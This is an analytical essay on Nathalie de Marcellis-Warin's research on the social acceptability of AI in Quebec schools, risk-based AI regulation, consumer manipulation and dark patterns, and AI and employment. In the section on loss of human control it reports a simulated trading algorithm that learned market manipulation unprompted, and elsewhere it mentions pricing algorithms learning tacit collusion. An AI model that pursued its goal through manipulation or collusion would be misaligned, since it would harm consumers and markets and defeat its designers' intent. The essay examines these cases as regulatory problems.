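Fournis and Fortin (2015), in *Une définition territoriale de l'acceptabilité sociale*, call social acceptability an "embarrassing" concept. Scholars first used it in risk management, de Marcellis-Warin's field, and Fournis and Fortin criticise later research that portrayed opponents as deviants who lacked information or as an obstacle to overcome. They distinguish acceptance, which is one possible outcome, from acceptability, the political process in which a society works out what would make a project acceptable or unacceptable to it. That process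 can properly end in refusal.

Batellier (2016), in *Acceptabilité sociale des grands projets à fort impact socio-environnemental au Québec*, examined 250 abstracts and 37 longer texts and identified twelve common assumptions that he considers unsound. They include the ideas that people oppose projects because they are ill-informed, that opposition reflects a lack of trust in the promoter, that more information brings more support, and that a majority in favour justifies going ahead. He proposes starting instead from the premise that any public response may be legitimate, rational and informed. Batellier is hardly a neutral observer, since he took an active part in several of the disputes he analyses. Most of his evidence concerns large physical projects, but he suggests that the analysis may extend to technologies and public policies.

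Much of Batellier's criticism fits the parents' survey. Some parents refused in every case, even after hearing about the benefits and safeguards, so more communication is an odd remedy for them in particular. We also learn little from an 80% majority about the minority who would bear the harm if a system leaked a child's file or misjudged a child's abilities. But Batellier is closer to de Marcellis-Warin on trust than their disagreement suggests. He cites research on carbon storage in which people who could not assess a technology judged those in charge of it instead. Trusting or distrusting those in charge can then be a sensible substitute for knowledge.

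In *Penser l'acceptabilité sociale*, Gendron (2014) defines social acceptability as a collective judgment, based on shared values, that a project is better than the known alternatives, including the status quo. This definition raises a different problem, because parents in the survey judged each tool by itself. They did not choose between a tutoring application and a human tutor, or between a dashboard and another special-education teacher. Extra staff could also provide the benefits these parents valued most, which were help for struggling and disabled pupils. Many parents who accepted the software might have preferred extra staff at the same cost.

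De Marcellis-Warin's earlier work answers these critics better than the parents' study does. In *Perception des risques au Québec*, De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2017) set out three levels of public involvement. The public has no influence when authorities only inform people, and some when authorities also consult them by collecting their opinions. The third level is *concertation*, in which citizens debate the issue and share power over the decision. In their 2016 survey, 83% of Quebecers wanted the government to consult citizens or community groups on major projects and public decisions. De Marcellis-Warin can't fairly be accused of reducing social acceptability to publicity, since she holds that information alone gives people no influence.

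De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier also have a fair reason for wanting to correct public perceptions. Only 12% of Quebecers saw a great or very great risk in floods, although floods are the province's main natural hazard. The public worried too little about floods, and telling people so might help them protect their homes. The argument is weaker for AI in schools, because nobody had a comparable record of harm for judging whether parents' fears were mistaken. The chapter also presents public involvement as a remedy for low acceptability, but it develops only information and consultation, not the level at which citizens share power.

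In the parents' study, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call for actively including parents and taking their concerns into account, and describe an alliance of parents, teachers and schools as more than a strategy for winning support. They concede that parents' refusals may be "legitimate" caution, but add that the refusals may equally reflect ideological resistance. In either case, they recommend a considerable investment in communication and awareness campaigns. If the caution is legitimate, a school could also change the tool, decide not to buy it, or exempt the child.

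The objection therefore weakens the recommendations more than the measurements. The survey gives the number and profile of the parents who refuse, which any serious response to them would need, but it doesn't establish why they refuse. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can ask those 356 parents why. Interviews with similar parents would show whether they want better information, different safeguards or no AI at all.

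It is also uncertain whether consulting parents would bring agreement. The introductory article *L'acceptabilité sociale, une question de démocratie participative ?* notes that researchers have seldom studied how participation affects social acceptability. The ministry has meanwhile moved on to ethical guidance. Vallerand drafted this guidance, *Recommandations éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle en éducation* (2026), and Obvia coordinated the work. The ethics committee behind it brought together Obvia, the school-software supplier GRICS, the AI institute Mila, and specialists in law, AI ethics and education. Parents' associations had helped prepare the survey but are not named as members of the committee.

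## How does she think AI should be governed?

De Marcellis-Warin favours risk-based regulation, in which riskier uses of AI face stricter rules. She has argued for this with Frédéric Marty, of France's national research centre CNRS, and Thierry Warin, of the business school HEC Montréal. She and her co-authors would also give regulators, investors and customers ways to check on algorithms, to stop firms from manipulating consumers. She has contributed to Quebec's debate on AI and jobs mainly by leading a consultation, so its proposals are those of the participants.

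### Rules that grow with the risk

In *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques. Perspectives économiques et éthiques*, de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin (2025) ask whether the European Union's AI Act is adequate for advanced AI, including generative AI and what they call "conscious AI". According to CIRANO's *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025), they propose requirements proportionate to the risk each application poses, to protect people while supporting technical progress.

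The Act is an example of such grading. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, the same two things that parents rated in the school survey. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. Chatbots and some other systems must make clear that people are dealing with AI, and most remaining software faces few new duties.

The Act does not apply to Quebec's schools, but the dashboard from the parents' survey, which analyses a class for learning problems, can illustrate its rules. If the dashboard inferred pupils' emotions from their faces, the Act would ban it unless it did so for medical or safety reasons. If it analysed marks and exercises, it would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate learning outcomes. Its supplier would then have to manage risks throughout the product's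 life, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and design the software so that a person can oversee it. The school would have to assign competent staff to that oversight. None of these duties would apply to a program that only helped the teacher lay out a newsletter.

Most of this does not yet apply to schools in Europe. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as machinery. Until those duties apply, nobody can say from experience whether the central part of the European scheme works.

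### The economic case, and where it runs out

The three authors draw on law and economics, which compares the cost of a rule with the harm it prevents. Suppose a safety check costs $50,000 and halves the chance of harm. For a film recommender with a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, the check prevents $500 of expected harm, far less than it costs. For a recruitment system with a 10% chance of causing $5 million of harm, it prevents $250,000, five times its cost. A uniform rule would either require a wasteful check on the film recommender or leave the recruitment system unchecked.

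De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues want regulation to remain flexible and to combine ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, with ex post measures, such as fines and lawsuits, which follow it. Every firm bears the cost of ex ante rules, including firms whose products would never have hurt anyone. Ex post measures are cheaper when harm is rare, but they deter poorly when nobody can detect or undo the harm.

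This arithmetic needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for a catastrophe that has never happened. The authors therefore invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They hypothesize that it is crucial for anticipating and reducing potential catastrophic risks from AI, and they present the need for flexibility as a hypothesis too. Precaution conflicts with proportionality, because it favours acting before the evidence is in, while proportionality requires evidence that the danger justifies the cost. A regulator applying both would need a threshold for moving from one to the other, and the abstract does not give one.

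Grading by use has a further weakness with general-purpose systems. The same language model can draft a lesson plan for one customer and a fraudulent email for another, and some of its dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use for it. The EU dealt with this by adding separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic" risks. The 2025 article covers generative AI, and its general answer is precaution and flexible rules, which would let authorities act on a model before they know all its uses. But if requirements depend on "each application", as CIRANO puts it, the model still needs a separate grade.

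### When the public fears something else

Experts may also rate as low-risk what the public fears most, such as the loss of human contact that troubled Quebecers in 2018. The harm to a lonely patient who can no longer reach a human being is hard to express as a probability of injury or a breach of rights. Conversely, the public may pay little attention to a serious danger.

CIRANO lists social acceptability, accountability and fairness among the ethical challenges that the article covers, but does not say whether public opinion or expert assessment should prevail when they conflict. De Marcellis-Warin recommends informing and consulting the public about other risks, but that does not settle what a regulator should do if people who have been informed and consulted still object to a use that experts consider safe.

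One way around the problem is to write the public's concern directly into the rules. Participants in a 2023 Quebec workshop that de Marcellis-Warin co-led wanted people to still be able to reach a human when essential services go digital. A rule requiring this would apply whatever grade the software received.

### How firms can steer consumers

Her most detailed work on AI regulation is about markets. She wrote the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* (2020) with Marty, Warin and Eva Thelisson of the AI Transparency Institute, and it appeared in French in 2021 as *Intelligence artificielle et manipulations des comportements de marché*. The paper opens with two settlements from November 2020. Apple agreed to pay $113 million over software that slowed iPhones to cope with failing batteries. Zoom settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, which accused the company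 of overstating its encryption and installing a hidden web server that bypassed other companies' protections on users' computers.

Customers could not have seen either problem before they bought, and most would not have noticed it afterwards. By the time the commission acted, Zoom had grown from 10 million daily users to 300 million. Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who dissented from the settlement, argued that such deception also harms honest competitors, because a firm that skimps on security can grow faster than one that pays for it.

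De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can harm consumers. It can narrow their choices, as when a recommender shows people only products that resemble their past purchases. It can bias their decisions without limiting their choices. It can also let a firm exploit what it knows about a customer. If someone would pay $80 for a product that everyone can buy for $50, that person gains $30. A firm that can predict this can charge that customer $80 and keep the $30 itself. The sale still takes place, so economists see no loss of efficiency, but money has moved from the customer to the firm.

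Firms use "dark patterns", designs that lead people to choose against their own interests. Some pressure people to act, such as a countdown clock or a message that another customer has just bought the same item. Others add friction, which the economist Richard Thaler calls "sludge". A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long procedure to cancel. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, alleged in a lawsuit that installing the game on an Android phone without Google's app store could take 16 steps or more, with warnings along the way. That is one side's account in a commercial dispute, but it illustrates how a platform can discourage people from using an option without removing it.

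The best evidence in the paper comes from an experiment by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz with 1,762 American internet users. The share who accepted a data-protection plan was 11% without dark patterns, 26% with mild ones and 42% with aggressive ones.

AI would make such methods more effective by predicting which customer is vulnerable to which stimulus, and when. This is a reasonable inference from what prediction software can do, but the experiment tested the designs themselves and not AI that adapts them to each person, so the size of the added effect is unknown.

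More information does not always protect people either. She and her co-authors cite research in which people who had more control over their privacy settings disclosed more, because feeling in control made them less careful. This is a problem for any law that relies mainly on informing consumers and asking for their consent.

Weaker competition can also harm consumers. A dominant platform with enough data may spot a promising rival early and copy it or buy it. Pricing algorithms may also learn, without any agreement between their owners, that everyone earns more when nobody cuts prices. Competition authorities would then struggle to prove intent to collude.

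### Checking algorithms

De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues propose that regulators use their own algorithms. Before companies deploy pricing software, a regulator could run the competing programs together in a simulation and measure how quickly they settle on high prices. It could then limit how often prices may change. Once the software is in use, the regulator could search market data for patterns that would make commercial sense only if there were an abuse, and the company would have to explain them. Financial regulators already monitor high-speed trading this way.

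Consumers could use "counter-algorithms" to detect manipulation or to send false signals about themselves. She and her co-authors acknowledge that the educated consumers most likely to have such tools are the least likely to need them. A firm can also keep its dark patterns mild enough to go unnoticed by informed customers but still work on everyone else.

Of their proposals, they give the most space to a trust index. A company answers weighted questions about its data, security, legal compliance, ethics and human oversight of its algorithms, and receives scores it can compare with other firms' scores. An independent expert checks the documents supporting the answers. The company publishes the scores on its website and in its annual report, where customers and investors can use them.

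Thelisson's institute developed the index, so the paper partly argues for a co-author's product. It illustrates the scoring with sample charts but does not test whether firms with high scores treat consumers better. A company willing to mislead customers about its encryption might also answer the questionnaire falsely, so the expert's review is the most important part of the scheme. The authors doubt that the index would be enough to give consumers full confidence. They expect lasting change to need legislation too, and they call for a general, worldwide obligation on companies to report each year on their responsible conduct.

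In a 2022 follow-up, *Artificial intelligence and consumer manipulations*, de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and the same colleagues were warier of the law. They warned that ex ante regulation and transparency requirements "may be insufficient, if not counterproductive", and put more weight on counter-algorithms and corporate self-assessment. The 2025 article, written without Thelisson, gives public rules a larger role again. The difference in subject probably explains part of this change, since an overpriced purchase is a smaller and more reversible harm than a catastrophe.

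### Loss of human control

The 2020 paper also discusses a learning algorithm that Mizuta reported on in May 2020. While trading in a simulated market, the algorithm learned on its own that market manipulation was the best investment strategy, although its designer had not intended this. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues conclude that regulators must prevent AI from doing this in real markets. They also favour strict liability, under which whoever controls the system and profits from it pays for the damage, even if nobody can prove fault.

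Strict liability suits this case, because a rule based on intent would leave the victims with nobody to sue. But strict liability would do much less against a disaster too large for any company to pay for, which is a good reason for the precaution that she and her co-authors recommended in 2025. The "catastrophic risks" in their abstract could include people losing control of AI altogether, particularly as the abstract also mentions conscious AI, but it describes no such scenario. Her documented position is therefore that regulators should take precautions against AI catastrophes in general. It doesn't cover how likely a loss of control is or how to prevent one.

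### The Montreal Declaration

Prudence was already one of the ten principles of the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which the Université de Montréal published in final form in December 2018. The others are well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, responsibility and sustainable development. The university had launched a draft in November 2017 with seven principles, which did not include prudence. More than 500 people then took part in a public consultation, with workshops where citizens and experts discussed scenarios of future AI use.

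Under the Declaration's principle of prudence, everyone involved in developing AI should anticipate its harmful consequences as far as possible and take steps to avoid them. Systems should pass strict reliability and security tests before they reach the market. Developers should restrict access to an algorithm if its misuse would probably endanger public health or safety. This principle is close to the precaution in the 2025 article, except that the Declaration is voluntary.

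De Marcellis-Warin sat on the committee behind the Declaration, but her IVADO biography doesn't describe her contribution, so the wording on prudence can't be attributed to her.

### What employers would report

Voluntary commitments are easier to judge when companies publish comparable information about them. In *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance* (2025), Anne-Marie Hubert, de Marcellis-Warin, Tania Saba and Thierry Warin look for ways to monitor the "Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work", a set of six commitments endorsed that year. They propose to use the sustainability information that companies already give investors.

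Existing indicators cover much of what is needed, according to CIRANO's summary of the report, including working conditions, dialogue with employees, health and safety, training, bias and the protection of personal information. The main gap concerns the risks and opportunities of AI systems themselves. For instance, a company may publish its training hours without disclosing that software now assigns its employees' shifts. The report proposes drawing on international technical standards for managing AI to fill this gap, and creating a Franco-Canadian forum to develop further indicators.

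These indicators would be voluntary, a weaker demand than the worldwide reporting obligation of 2020, and companies with something to hide could leave them out. A voluntary measure may still be useful as a trial, because legislators can hardly require companies to report something nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Advice on jobs and training

De Marcellis-Warin reached the Quebec government most directly through a national consultation on AI regulation run by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec. She and Éric Gingras, president of the trade union federation Centrale des syndicats du Québec, led its discussions on employment. CIRANO (2024) reports that the consultation's leaders discussed the recommendations with the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, on 16 February 2024.

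The employment group met at CIRANO on 26 June 2023 and brought together unions, employers, researchers and regulators of the professions. Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle sur le travail et l'emploi* (2024) summarises the participants' views. One of their two main proposals was to modernise labour law and keep reviewing it as the technology changes. Among other things, they wanted limits on how employers monitor staff and a right to work in French with AI tools. Some warned that rigid rules would discourage small businesses from adopting AI.

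The second proposal was a national policy on continuing training, from primary school to the end of working life. It would include a register of AI skills, to show which ones Quebec lacks, and incentives to take courses. Participants did not want to leave the teaching to big technology companies, whose interests would influence it.

Nobody knew how many workers would need retraining. One expert cited an International Labour Organization estimate that 5% of jobs were at risk, and another cited a study that put the figure as high as 96%. Estimates so far apart can't be measuring the same thing, and they are little help to a government that has to plan retraining courses. So participants wanted Quebec to forecast its labour needs better.

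They also recognised that some workers could not retrain, and several wanted a stronger safety net, with measures such as early retirement. This part of their advice comes closest to the public's priorities in 2018 and would also help people who do not want to retrain.

Professionals in the 2021 study wanted their professional orders to certify digital tools. Some participants in 2023 went further and suggested regulating certain AI occupations, such as data scientist, under rules like those in Quebec's Professional Code. An order can discipline an accountant who relies on faulty software, but the engineer who built it may not belong to an order. Regulating the engineer would divide responsibility more fairly, though it would do little about software from abroad.

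De Marcellis-Warin's own recent remarks are more general. Opening a closed-door panel on digital sovereignty, data sharing and AI governance in Canada on 19 January 2026, she stressed dialogue between governments and the role of research in informing public decisions, according to CIRANO's *Bulletin Mensuel* (2026).
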